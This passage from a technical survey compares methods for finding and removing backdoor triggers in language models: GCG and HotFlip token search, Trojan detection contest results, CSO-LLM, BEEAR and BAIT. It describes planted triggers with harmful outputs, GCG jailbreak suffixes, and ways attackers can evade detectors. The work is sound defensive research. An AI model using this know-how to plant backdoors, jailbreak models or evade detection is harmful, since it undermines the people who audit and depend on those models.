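Li and colleagues give this as a reason why their 2026 method, CSO-LLM, looks for the planted trigger. They also argue that a defender should repair a model only after finding a backdoor in it, because repairs can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Zeng and colleagues instead proposed running BEEAR on every model before release.

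A trigger string can also remain useful after the model changes. Companies often download a pretrained model and fine-tune it for their own task. This shifts the model's activations, so a pattern found in the original may not match the fine-tuned copy, but the trigger's words stay the same. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2025) therefore searches for trigger words in the pretrained model, then filters inputs for those words and trains the model to ignore them. It reports finding at least 98.3% of the backdoors in tests on 15 pretrained models. However, the tests used models such as BERT, which are much smaller than today's chat models, and the search drew candidate words from a list of only 7,000.

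Researchers can try strings even on models whose weights are secret. Zou and colleagues found suffixes using open-weight models, then tried several of them on each of 388 harmful requests to GPT-3.5, which complied with 86.6% of the requests.

### From HotFlip to GCG

Token search with gradients goes back to attacks on text classifiers. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a network that read news stories one character at a time. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto switched the network's label from "World" to "Sci/Tech".

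Testing every possible single-character change to a text of $L$ characters, with an alphabet of size $V$, would take about $L \times V$ runs of the model. HotFlip estimates the effects of all these changes from one forward and one backward pass, using the slope formula given earlier. To combine changes, it uses beam search, which keeps a few of the best altered texts and changes each one further. On average, the attack needed to change only about 4% of the characters.

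Ebrahimi and colleagues found some early evidence that training on real text protects a classifier better than training on perturbed vectors. Their attack succeeded 98% of the time against the original classifier, 87% after training on examples with noise added to the embeddings, and 69% after training on text that HotFlip had altered. The classifier was small and had no backdoor, so the result may not carry over to language models.

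HotFlip searches for changes to a single text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) adapted the search to find strings that work on many texts, as a backdoor trigger does. The adapted search starts from a filler such as "the the the", averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and replaces the tokens one position at a time, again with beam search. For a classifier of movie reviews, it found "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting these words in front of positive reviews cut the classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

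Nobody had planted a backdoor in that classifier, so to a defender the string would be a false positive. Wallace and colleagues also had to ban sentiment words, using a published list, because the search could otherwise return words like "amazing", which obviously affect a sentiment classifier. Defenders face both problems when they search for backdoors.

### One step of GCG

GCG uses the same gradient estimate but checks it more carefully. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of six tokens, each embedded as two numbers, and the string so far is "the lamp". The loss is 4.0, so the model gives the unwanted answer a probability of about 2%. The loss gradient is (−0.5, −0.4) at the first position and (0.3, −0.6) at the second.

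| Token | Embedding | Estimated change if it replaces "the" | Estimated change if it replaces "lamp" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0) | – | −0.3 |
| lamp | (1, 0) | −0.5 | – |
| tell | (1, 2) | −1.3 | −1.2 |
| blue | (−1, 2) | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| soon | (2, 0) | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| salt | (0, −2) | +0.8 | +0.9 |

One step then goes like this:

1. **Score every swap.** The gradient with respect to the one-hot choice of token is each token's embedding multiplied by the gradient at that position. For "tell" in the first position this is 1 × (−0.5) + 2 × (−0.4) = −1.3. Subtracting the current token's score, which is 0 for "the", gives the estimated change in the loss.
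2. **Make a shortlist of the best $k$ tokens for each position.** With $k = 2$, these are "tell" and "soon" for the first position and "blue" and "tell" for the second.
3. **Draw a random batch of single swaps from the shortlists and run the model on each.** Say that the batch is "tell lamp", "the blue" and "the tell", and that their real losses are 3.1, 4.4 and 3.6.
4. **Keep the best string in the batch.** This is "tell lamp", which raises the probability of the unwanted answer to about 4.5%. The next step starts from there with a new gradient.

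The swap with the best gradient estimate was "blue", which should have lowered the loss to 2.2 but raised it instead. GCG tests its candidates because these estimates can be wrong. The random draw also left out "soon lamp", which might have been even better. The published algorithm always moves to the best string in the batch, even if the old string was better, so the loss can go up between steps.

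Zou and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps on 20-token strings, with $k = 256$ and a batch size of 512. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 possible single-token swaps at each step. GCG shortlists 5,120 of these and tests 512 from the shortlist.

An earlier method, AutoPrompt, works almost identically but picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there. If it had picked the second position in the example, it would have missed "tell lamp". This small difference had a large effect. GCG made the chat model Vicuna-7B output 88% of the target harmful strings exactly, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt and none for two methods that relax the choice of tokens. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded for 57% of strings and AutoPrompt for 3%.

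GCG searches for one string that works on many prompts by summing the gradients and losses over those prompts. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with a single prompt and adding another each time the string worked on all the prompts so far.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

A public contest, NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), soon tested whether token search could find planted triggers. One track asked entrants to find the triggers hidden in a language model. The organizers had fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, to produce 100 malicious target strings. Each target had ten triggers, for 1,000 in total. One trigger, "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap.", made the model output a command that damages a computer's settings.

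*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) reports that entrants had the weights of both the altered and the original models, all 100 target strings, and the triggers for 20 of the targets. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 targets. The organizers had used a form of adversarial training so that standard searches, including GCG, wouldn't easily find triggers.

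Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, explain the two scores. One was the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), which measured how closely the model's output matched the target when given the entrant's string. The other was recall, which measured how closely the entrant's strings matched the planted triggers. The organizers compared each planted trigger with the most similar string that the entrant had submitted for the same target, and averaged the results:

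$$\text{recall} = \operatorname*{mean}_{p \in P}\; \max_{s \in S}\; \mathrm{BLEU}(s, p).$$

Here $P$ is the set of planted triggers for one target, $S$ is the set of submitted strings, and BLEU measures how many words and short runs of words two texts share. This is a different measure from token recall, though it serves the same purpose. Maloyan and colleagues give these results:

| Method | Recall | REASR |
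|---|---|---|
| Universal adversarial triggers | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The organizers' training evidently worked against standard GCG, but not against an improved version. Straznickas and colleagues, who came first on the smaller model, made three main changes. They tuned the settings, which cut the average time to force a target from 120 seconds to 17. They also changed the loss. The usual loss adds up the losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ of the target's tokens, but a single unlikely token is enough to send the model off course, so they minimized

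$$\frac{1}{\omega}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\omega \ell_i}\Big)$$

instead, which gives more weight to the least likely tokens as $\omega$ grows.

The third change was to start the search from a known trigger for one target when looking for a string for a completely different target. This unexpectedly made the search much faster, sometimes taking only one to three steps. Straznickas and colleagues suggest that the planted backdoors may be connected inside the model, but they didn't find out how.

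With these changes they could force every target, but neither they nor anyone else identified the planted triggers. No entrant's recall was above 17%, and Straznickas and colleagues estimate that random inputs would score about 14–16%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which includes results from an entrant, puts the random score at 14% and concludes that the gap between the two scores casts doubt on whether such methods are suitable for auditing models.

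The reason seems to be that the planted triggers were not especially good solutions to the search problem. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from a planted trigger, it stayed there only about a third of the time and otherwise moved to a nearby string that made the target more likely. In the models from the contest's earlier development phase, it stayed only 5.5% of the time. Searching only for a low loss does not favor the planted trigger over these other strings, and changing the loss to favor planted triggers did not help.

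This weakens the case for token search, since a defender can't find poisoned training examples by searching for a string that was never in them. Entrants also had several advantages that most defenders lack, including the exact malicious outputs and the original model. But each of these backdoors tied one whole prompt to one exact output. The next contest used triggers that had to work alongside any request, which are a different target for search.

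### The 2024 contest on RLHF backdoors

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find the triggers in five copies of Llama-2-7B that had been backdoored through RLHF. Sheshadri and colleagues later tested LAT on the same models. Entrants submitted one string per model to be appended to every request, and a reward model scored the answers. The entry with the lowest total score won.

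The organizers told entrants that every model had a backdoor, what it did and where the trigger went. Entrants had the reward model and 42,000 training examples, and the strings they submitted had to be 5 to 15 tokens long. A month before the deadline, the organizers added that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

Twelve teams sent in valid entries. The table shows the average reward for the three prizewinners, where lower means more harmful answers:

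| Planted trigger | No trigger | Planted trigger | TML | Krystof Mitka | Cod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 | −6.1 |
| `23\/**9821;` | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 | −5.1 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 | −4.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 | −4.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 |

The two best teams, TML and Krystof Mitka, relied on a shortcut. All five models came from the same base model, and each one's trigger had appeared unusually often in its training data. The teams guessed that this had shifted the embeddings of the trigger's tokens, so they compared the five models' embedding matrices and looked for tokens whose rows differed most.

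TML kept the tokens that stood out in comparison with all four other models. For four of the five models, this reduced the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62, and the number of possible five-token strings from about $3 \times 10^{22}$ to at most about 900 million. TML then used random search, changing one token at a time and keeping the change if the reward fell. On two models that usually refused in the same words, TML instead used gradients to find tokens that made the refusal less likely.

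Mitka searched for the best order of the tokens that stood out and filled in gaps by hand. For the fifth model, the comparison identified "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". Encouraged by the hint about readable English, Mitka guessed "Global" and "ing", and so recovered the planted trigger except for its exclamation mark. Mitka also recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly.

The team Cod searched for strings that made harmful answers likely, without comparing models. It chose this objective because the reward model gives no gradient with respect to the trigger's tokens. Cod generated candidates with a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates the best ones, and refined them with GCG. The GCG steps produced the largest improvements, but the method failed on the fifth model.

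Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several models with the same embedding matrix but different backdoors. They had also poisoned 25% of the training data, although 5% is enough for this attack. The near-exact recoveries are therefore better evidence for comparing models than for token search. Cod's results are better evidence of what a search can do without that comparison. Cod found working triggers for four of the five models but recovered none of the planted ones.

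Planted triggers were much harder to beat here than in 2023. Only one submitted string, TML's for the fourth model, produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger, and it had no tokens in common with "ILoveAppleJuice". Perhaps a trigger that works on every request changes the model more than one that produces a single fixed output, but the contests differed in too many ways to be sure.

More recent work suggests that a model's weights alone can reveal part of a trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. Khilar also found that an attacker can defeat the method. Although one token is not a whole trigger, a reliable first token would be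 a good starting point for a search.

### How ordinary words hide a trigger

CSO-LLM provides the strongest evidence that token search can recover planted triggers. Li and colleagues treat the language model as a classifier and first show why a straightforward search fails.

They fine-tuned Flan-T5-small, a small language model, to label movie reviews "positive" or "negative". In 0.5% of the negative examples, they added "Tell me seriously." and changed the label to "positive". The backdoor then worked on every test review. To look for the trigger, they scored each candidate string $z$ by its margin:

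$$M_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_{-t}|}\sum_{s \ne t}\;\sum_{x \in D_s}\big[p(s \mid x, z) - p(t \mid x, z)\big].$$

Here $t$ is the suspected target answer, $D_s$ is a set of clean examples whose right answer is $s$, and $D_{-t}$ contains the examples whose right answer is not $t$. With $t$ = "positive", the margin is 1 if the model is certain that every negative review is negative, and −1 if the string makes it certain that every negative review is positive.

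Out of about 30,000 tokens, "Effective" had the lowest margin, at 0.241, and "seriously" ranked 830th, at 0.798. The complete trigger had a much lower margin of −0.988, but 1,891 other three-token strings had even lower margins. The lowest was −0.999, for "rolls deeply eficient". A sentiment classifier is supposed to react to positive words, so a search for strings that change its answer mostly finds positive words.

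This also ruins detection. In a clean model, the best three-token string reached −0.997, almost the same as in the backdoored one. When Li and colleagues used the margin alone to check a larger model, they flagged all ten clean models and correctly identified none of the backdoored ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which reviews a US research program on backdoors, calls false positives a persistent challenge throughout the program.

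A blacklist like the one Wallace and colleagues used is one remedy, but many tasks have no ready-made list of words to ban. Using the backdoored model to choose the words doesn't work well either. When Li and colleagues gave it the single word "seriously", it answered "positive" with a probability of at least 98%, so a rule banning words the model classifies as positive would probably have banned the trigger too.

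### Penalizing the ordinary route

CSO-LLM instead looks at how a string changes the answer. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activation of the last token at some middle layer when the model reads example $x$, and $\phi(x,z)$ the same activation with the candidate string added. Write $u_x = \phi(x,z) - \phi(x)$ for the shift that the string causes in a negative review's activation, and $v_{x,x'} = \phi(x') - \phi(x)$ for the step from that review to a genuinely positive one, $x'$. The penalty is the average cosine similarity of these two vectors over all such pairs of reviews:

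$$C_t(z) = \operatorname*{mean}_{x,\,x'}\; \cos(u_x,\, v_{x,x'}).$$

If the two are similar, the string works by making the review look positive, as "Effective" does. A neutral trigger produces the same answer without making the review look positive. For "Tell me seriously", the most common similarities were slightly below zero.

The search then minimizes $J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda C_t(z)$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. With $\lambda = 50$, the score of "Effective" is 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, and that of "seriously" is 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. Lower is better, so the order reverses:

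| Token | Margin | Cosine similarity | Rank by margin | Rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 1 | 2,354 |
| MUST | 0.422 | 0.213 | 5 | 724 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 830 | 2 |

In the published results, "MUST" scores better than "infectious" on both measures but ranks below it, so the exact ranks may be unreliable. However, the rise of "seriously" is far too large for this to matter.

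The defender can choose the layer and $\lambda$ without a model known to be clean, by making copies of the suspect model and planting a known trigger, "nb cf", in some of them. The defender then uses the layer where this trigger's shifts point most clearly away from the target class, and the value of $\lambda$ that best separates the copies with the new backdoor from those without it.

### Growing a trigger token by token

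With a usable score, CSO-LLM builds up a string for each possible target answer:

1. Score every token on its own and keep the best 20.
2. Add every token in the vocabulary to each of the 20, trying different orders, and keep the best 20 of the longer strings.
3. Repeat until an extra token improves the score by less than 5%.

Li and colleagues' formula for the number of strings to check gives about 6 million to reach a length of three with an English vocabulary of 58,000 tokens, instead of $2 \times 10^{14}$. But part of the trigger has to be among the best 20 from the start, so the penalty matters a great deal. At rank 830, "seriously" would have dropped out in the first round.

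In their 2025 paper, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li and colleagues used a similar search with a simpler penalty and an explicit blacklist that removed thousands of words. The trigger was "Tell me seriously". In one backdoored model, "seriously" ranked fifth among single tokens, "Tell seriously" eighth among pairs, and the full trigger second among triples, behind "Overall some treat". In another model, the full trigger ranked first, followed by "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously". The blacklist missed some positive words in other languages, such as the Romanian for "healthy", but none appeared among the best pairs.

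An attacker could try to defeat the search by training the model to ignore incomplete triggers. Li and colleagues did not test this.

### How much of the trigger it recovers

Li and colleagues tested the 2026 method on four models with up to 4 billion parameters and two tasks, sentiment and sorting questions into seven topics. They trained ten backdoored models for each setting, so a three-token trigger gives 30 tokens to find. They poisoned the data in two ways. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to an example and changes its answer to the target. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target answer. The comparison included three methods, DBS, PICCOLO and GBDA, that replace the choice of tokens with a continuous problem. For Qwen3-4B on the topic task, token recall for "Tell me seriously" was as follows:

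| Method | Clean-label | Dirty-label |
|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 25/30 | 30/30 |
| CSO-LLM with a simpler penalty | 12/30 | 10/30 |
| CSO-LLM without a penalty | 5/30 | 8/30 |
| Universal adversarial triggers | 8/30 | 0/30 |
| PICCOLO | 2/30 | 1/30 |
| DBS | 0/30 | 1/30 |
| GBDA | 0/30 | 0/30 |

In the other settings, CSO-LLM recovered between 22 and 30 of the 30 tokens. The alternatives sometimes did better than in the table. For example, the version with a simpler penalty recovered 18 of 30 on Flan-T5-large. A one-token trigger, "mb", was much easier to find. CSO-LLM found it in at least 8 of 10 models in every setting, and the version without a penalty found it every time in several settings.

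These results are far better than anyone achieved in 2023, and the method needed neither a clean copy of the model nor any known triggers. Comparing the versions of CSO-LLM makes it fairly clear that the penalty is responsible. However, the two simpler versions have exactly the same scores in three settings, which may be a mistake in the tables. The inversion tests also used only two triggers and did not include GCG, which also minimizes a loss without a penalty for ordinary words.

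An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that the penalty suppresses. CSO-LLM still detected the backdoor in all ten models with the trigger "magnificent" but in none with "fabulous magnificent". The drawback of that attack is that other positive words also set off the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%. A filter that removes out-of-place words from prompts also stopped the attack.

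The main limit is that the model must choose from a fixed set of single-token answers. The margin compares the probabilities of those answers, and the penalty requires clean examples of each one (the tests used 50). Neither can be computed this way for a chat model that complies with harmful requests or a coding model that writes insecure code. Li and colleagues expect the method to extend easily to a fixed set of longer answers, but they call free-form text the most challenging version of the problem.

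Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since extended the search to models that write free-form summaries, in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*. The backdoor makes the summaries several times longer and so more expensive. The search uses the increase in length instead of the margin, and they report that it again recovers the trigger's tokens. The defender still has to suspect that the backdoor affects length. In one version of the attack, the trigger is the instruction "Briefly summarize the above text", but the backdoor also responds to many synonyms of "briefly", so blocking the planted trigger would not be enough to stop it.

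## Speed and success in side-by-side tests

Latent search is much faster than token search, mostly because a token search has to run the model on every string it considers. Suppose a defender has $N$ prompts and GCG tests $B$ candidate strings at each step. One step of each search then takes:

| Search | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Latent perturbation | $N$ | $N$ |
| GCG | $N + BN$ | $N$ |

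Both searches need a gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass per prompt. GCG then runs each of the $B$ strings on all $N$ prompts. With $B = 256$ and the 150 prompts that BEEAR uses in each round, this adds 38,400 forward passes to the gradient's 150 forward and 150 backward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the GCG step takes the equivalent of 38,850 forward passes and the latent step 450. The ratio is about 86 to 1 for any number of prompts, and it would be about 172 to 1 with the batch of 512 that Zou and colleagues used.

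Both searches can avoid repeating some computation. When GCG looks for a suffix, it can store what the model computed for the prompt and reuse it for every candidate. A latent search at layer 9 only needs to run the first nine layers once, because the perturbation doesn't affect them. The latent search probably also needs fewer steps, because each step adjusts all 20,480 numbers in a perturbation like BEEAR's, while a GCG step changes one token.

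### BEEAR against GCG

Zeng and colleagues compared BEEAR with a version of it that uses GCG. This version finds one suffix that makes the model comply with many harmful requests, adds it to the requests, and trains the model to refuse them anyway. The training step uses the same procedure as BEEAR's, so the two methods differ mainly in whether they search over latent perturbations or tokens. GCG used a batch size of 256 and a shortlist of 256 tokens per position, and the suffix was 3 or 12 tokens long.

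The test used two copies of Llama-2-7b-Chat with the same 12-token trigger, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". One model responds to the trigger at the end of the prompt, which is where GCG was searching. The other responds to it at the start. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) with the planted trigger present:

| Method | Trigger at the end: ASR | Hours | Trigger at the start: ASR | Hours |
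|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.83% | – | 90.00% | – |
| GCG, 3 tokens | 41.66% | 11.4 | 87.50% | 10.1 |
| GCG, 12 tokens | 6.55% | 22.7 | 79.16% | 20.8 |
| BEEAR | 5.00% | 0.1 | 8.33% | 0.1 |

When the suffix had the same length and position as the trigger, GCG removed the backdoor about as well as BEEAR. The gap between 6.55% and 5.00% is about two of the 120 test requests, and GPT-4 judged slightly fewer answers fully harmful after GCG (3.33%) than after BEEAR (4.17%). BEEAR's advantage on this model was speed. On the other model, GCG barely weakened the backdoor, so BEEAR was both more effective and faster.

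It is unclear whether the hours are elapsed time or total GPU time. Zeng and colleagues write of 22.7 GPU hours on eight H100 GPUs, but their results table gives the unit only as "hours". If 22.7 is the elapsed time on all eight GPUs, GCG used about 182 GPU hours. If it is the total across the GPUs, the run took less than three hours. The comparison holds either way, provided both methods' times are in the same unit. Zeng and colleagues put BEEAR's saving at 200 times, but this is a rough figure, because 0.1 hours could be anything from three to nine minutes.

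The test also covers only one GCG setup and one trigger. The winners of the 2023 contest tuned GCG to run about seven times faster, and a defender could run it again at the start of the prompt. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger's length or position would have to keep guessing, whereas BEEAR perturbed the same five positions in both models. Zeng and colleagues do not report which suffixes GCG found, so the test measures removal, not how well GCG recovers a trigger.

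### The cost of training against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues made a similar comparison for jailbreaks, using models with no planted backdoors. The token-search method was R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defense), which trains a chat model to refuse harmful requests even when they include suffixes found by GCG. The latent method combined latent adversarial training (LAT) at four layers with perturbations of the embeddings.

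The latent method needed 9 times as many forward and backward passes as ordinary refusal training, and R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many. R2D2 therefore needed more than 700 times as many passes as the latent method, but only about 36 times as many GPU hours. Much of this discrepancy is probably because a GPU can process many of GCG's candidates in parallel, which the count of passes ignores. The ratio of 86 to 1 for a single step may exaggerate the difference in running time for the same reason.

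Even R2D2 was practical to run at this scale. It took less than 12 hours on eight GPUs, or less than 96 GPU hours, so the latent method must have taken less than three GPU hours.

R2D2 cut the success rate of GCG attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat from 16.8% to 0.7%. The latent method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure of robustness and general performance, so its main advantage was again that it needed less compute.

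Training on GCG suffixes works better against jailbreaks than against backdoors. An attacker who wants to jailbreak a model may well use GCG, so the training suffixes resemble the ones the model will face, but a planted trigger need not resemble anything GCG finds. This may be why the training worked for R2D2, while one of the models Zeng and colleagues tested still had an attack success rate of 79.16% after it.

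### One objective, searched both ways

CSO-LLM offers a cleaner comparison, because Li and colleagues minimized the same objective, $J_t = M_t + \lambda C_t$, over embeddings and over tokens. The embedding version builds up a sequence of vectors in much the same way as the token version builds up a string:

1. For one possible target answer, append a vector of zeros to the embeddings of every clean example. Adjust it with 200 steps of gradient descent on $J_t$.
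2. Keep that vector fixed, append another and adjust the new one.
3. Stop when a new vector improves the objective by less than 5%.
4. Record how strongly the vectors push the model towards the target answer, then repeat the search for the other possible answers.

Both versions then use the same rule to decide whether the model has a backdoor. The evidence for an answer $t$ is $-M_t$, the margin with its sign reversed, so higher values are more suspicious. If there are only two answers, Li and colleagues flag the model when the larger value exceeds 0.9. If there are at least five, they compare the largest value, $\mu^*$, with the rest. They fit a distribution $G$ to the values for the other $K-1$ answers and calculate

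$$p = 1 - G(\mu^*)^{K-1},$$

which is the probability that the largest of $K-1$ ordinary values would be at least as high as $\mu^*$. They flag the model if this is below 0.05.

The table compares the two versions with three earlier methods. PICCOLO and DBS relax the choice of tokens, and CLIBE perturbs the inside of the model. Li and colleagues measured the times on a sentiment task with a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model and a single A100 GPU. The sentiment results come from the same kind of model, and the topic results come from a 4-billion-parameter one.

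| Method | Minutes per model | Sentiment: backdoors detected | Sentiment: false alarms | Topics: backdoors detected | Topics: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, embeddings | 20 | 71 of 80 | 1 of 10 | 35 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
| CSO-LLM, tokens | 1,400 | 75 of 80 | 1 of 10 | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 |
| PICCOLO | 60 | 71 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| DBS | 8 | 21 of 80 | 10 of 10 | 15 of 40 | 9 of 10 |
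| CLIBE | 15 | 22 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 40 | 10 of 10 |

Searching over embeddings was 70 times faster than searching over tokens and nearly as accurate. Li and colleagues tested four models on both tasks. Across all these tests, embedding search detected 412 of 480 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 10 of 80 clean ones, while token search detected 448 and wrongly flagged 5. Embedding search therefore missed about twice as many backdoors. Li and colleagues suspect that embedding search does slightly worse because its vectors need not resemble the embeddings of real tokens.

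The time difference matters more as the number of possible answers grows. To reach a length of three tokens, the token version scans the vocabulary about 101 times for each answer: once for single tokens, the equivalent of 40 times for pairs, and the equivalent of 60 times for triples. Two answers require 202 scans, at about seven minutes each on the small Qwen3 model. Seven answers require 707 scans, which would take more than three days at the same speed, while the embedding version would take a little over an hour.

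Continuous search alone does not guarantee accuracy, though. DBS was the fastest method in the table, but it flagged nearly every clean model. PICCOLO did as well as the embedding version of CSO-LLM on sentiment but almost completely failed on topics. The penalty on ordinary words matters more. Without it, even the token version flagged at least 8 of the 10 clean models in every setting that Li and colleagues report.

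The token version takes 1,400 minutes, but it detects backdoors slightly better and recovers the trigger, which the embedding version doesn't do. A defender with many models to check could run the embedding version on all of them, then run the token version only on the flagged models.

### When the defender doesn't know the output

All these searches relied on some knowledge of the target output, either "Sure" or one of seven topics. If a backdoor makes a model write a particular sentence, the defender may not know that sentence. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{31}$ possible seven-token sequences, too many to search for separately.

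In 2025, Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, tested whether a search could find the trigger and the output together. They started from the idea that a trigger makes a model respond to different prompts in the same way. In each phase of their procedure, the search changes the candidate trigger $b$ to make the model's next-token probabilities as similar as possible across prompts. It then takes the most probable token as the next token of the output, adds it to the prompts and moves on to the next phase. At phase $t$ it minimizes

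$$\sum_{i \ne j} \mathrm{KL}\big[P_t(x_i \oplus b)\,\|\,P_t(x_j \oplus b)\big] \;-\; \sum_i \sum_{k<t} \log P\big(\hat a_k \mid x_i \oplus b,\, \hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_{k-1}\big).$$

Here $P_t(x_i \oplus b)$ is the next-token distribution for prompt $x_i$, KL measures how much two distributions differ, and $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_{t-1}$ are the output tokens found so far. The second sum preserves those tokens when the trigger changes.

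In one test, the trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky" and the output was a sentence endorsing cruelty to animals. Shen and colleagues tried GCG, universal adversarial triggers and two methods that relax the choice of tokens. All four failed, with a loss of about 4.5 after 1,000 iterations, compared with 0.1 for the planted trigger and output. The loss also tended to jump whenever a new phase began, perhaps because each added output token made the problem harder.

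Shen and colleagues then ran five such methods on 122 models, about half of them backdoored. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Average AUC | Average seconds per model |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.62 | 1,051 |
| Universal adversarial triggers | 0.60 | 1,903 |
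| GBDA (relaxation) | 0.62 | 977 |
| PEZ (relaxation) | 0.60 | 895 |
| DBS (relaxation) | 0.64 | 1,135 |
| BAIT | 0.98 | 794 |

Even these low scores required a lenient test. Shen and colleagues first counted how often the recovered trigger produced exactly the recovered output, but for almost every model it never did. They switched to measuring how similar the model's output was to the recovered output. By this measure, GCG flagged every model in three of the eight groups, including the clean ones.

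Most of the backdoors were unusually hard to invert. In 110 of the 122 models, any backdoor needed two trigger phrases, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. The attacker had trained the model to ignore either phrase alone, which leaves few partial effects for a token search to follow. But the five methods still scored only 0.58 to 0.67 on the other 12 models, which used ordinary triggers.

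Not knowing the output seems to be a large part of the problem. Entrants in the 2023 contest had the exact outputs, and the winning team's version of GCG could force every one of them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI program, gives further evidence. Purdue University's trigger inversion scored an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94 in the program's five earlier language rounds, which used tasks such as classifying sentiment and picking out names. Shen and Cheng are from the same Purdue team, so inexperience with these methods is unlikely to explain the poor results on generative models.

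None of the five methods perturbs hidden activations, so the results don't show how well a search like BEEAR's would detect backdoors. Such a search would also need another way to choose a target output, since a perturbation that can produce almost any output doesn't reveal which one the attacker planted.

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's output can sometimes search for strings that change something measurable instead, such as the length of a summary, as Li and colleagues did. The planted trigger made summaries of legal cases 6.2 to 7.3 times as long in backdoored models but changed their length by less than 7% in clean ones.

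### Looking for the output instead of the trigger

BAIT searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger, using a side effect of how language models learn. A model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it. When the poisoned examples all end in the same sentence, the model learns that the trigger leads to the sentence and also that each part of the sentence leads to the next. The model may then complete the sentence from its first word or two, without the trigger.

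Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability of the $t$-th output token when the earlier ones are already in place, over prompts in general. Then

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{V-1}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned, $m$ is the output's length, and $V$ is the vocabulary size. $\alpha$ is the probability that the model gives the whole output when the trigger is present, and $\beta$ is the corresponding probability for the right answers to clean examples. Because the last term is divided by $V-1$, it nearly vanishes, and the bound becomes roughly $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and a ten-token output, it is about 0.78 for the last token, even if the attacker poisoned only 1% of the data.

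The derivation assumes that the trigger and the attacker's output appear only in poisoned examples. This is reasonable for a whole malicious sentence but less so for its opening words, which is why BAIT needs some extra care at the start. In one model the output was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." BAIT finds it as follows:

1. Try every token in the vocabulary as a possible first word, and add it to the end of 20 ordinary prompts. One of these tokens is "We".
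2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts. After "We", the average is 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so simply taking the likeliest token would lead to "We are looking for an experienced web developer".
3. When the probabilities are spread over several tokens like this, look one step ahead for each of the top five. After "We are", the likeliest next token has a probability of 0.17. After "We have", "kidnapped" has a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chooses "have".
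4. Continue for up to 20 tokens, giving up on a first word if the model becomes too uncertain. Flag the model if the average probability along the best sequence exceeds 0.9.

BAIT only has to search through possible first words and uses no gradients, so it can check models whose weights are secret, as long as their provider reveals some next-token probabilities. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into three OpenAI models. They detected the backdoors in all three and recovered the exact output in two. BAIT also correctly classified 20 models with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

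Latent perturbation is sometimes slower than trigger inversion. It took about five minutes on Llama-2-7B models, which have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but about 40 minutes on Gemma-7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000, twice as long as GCG.

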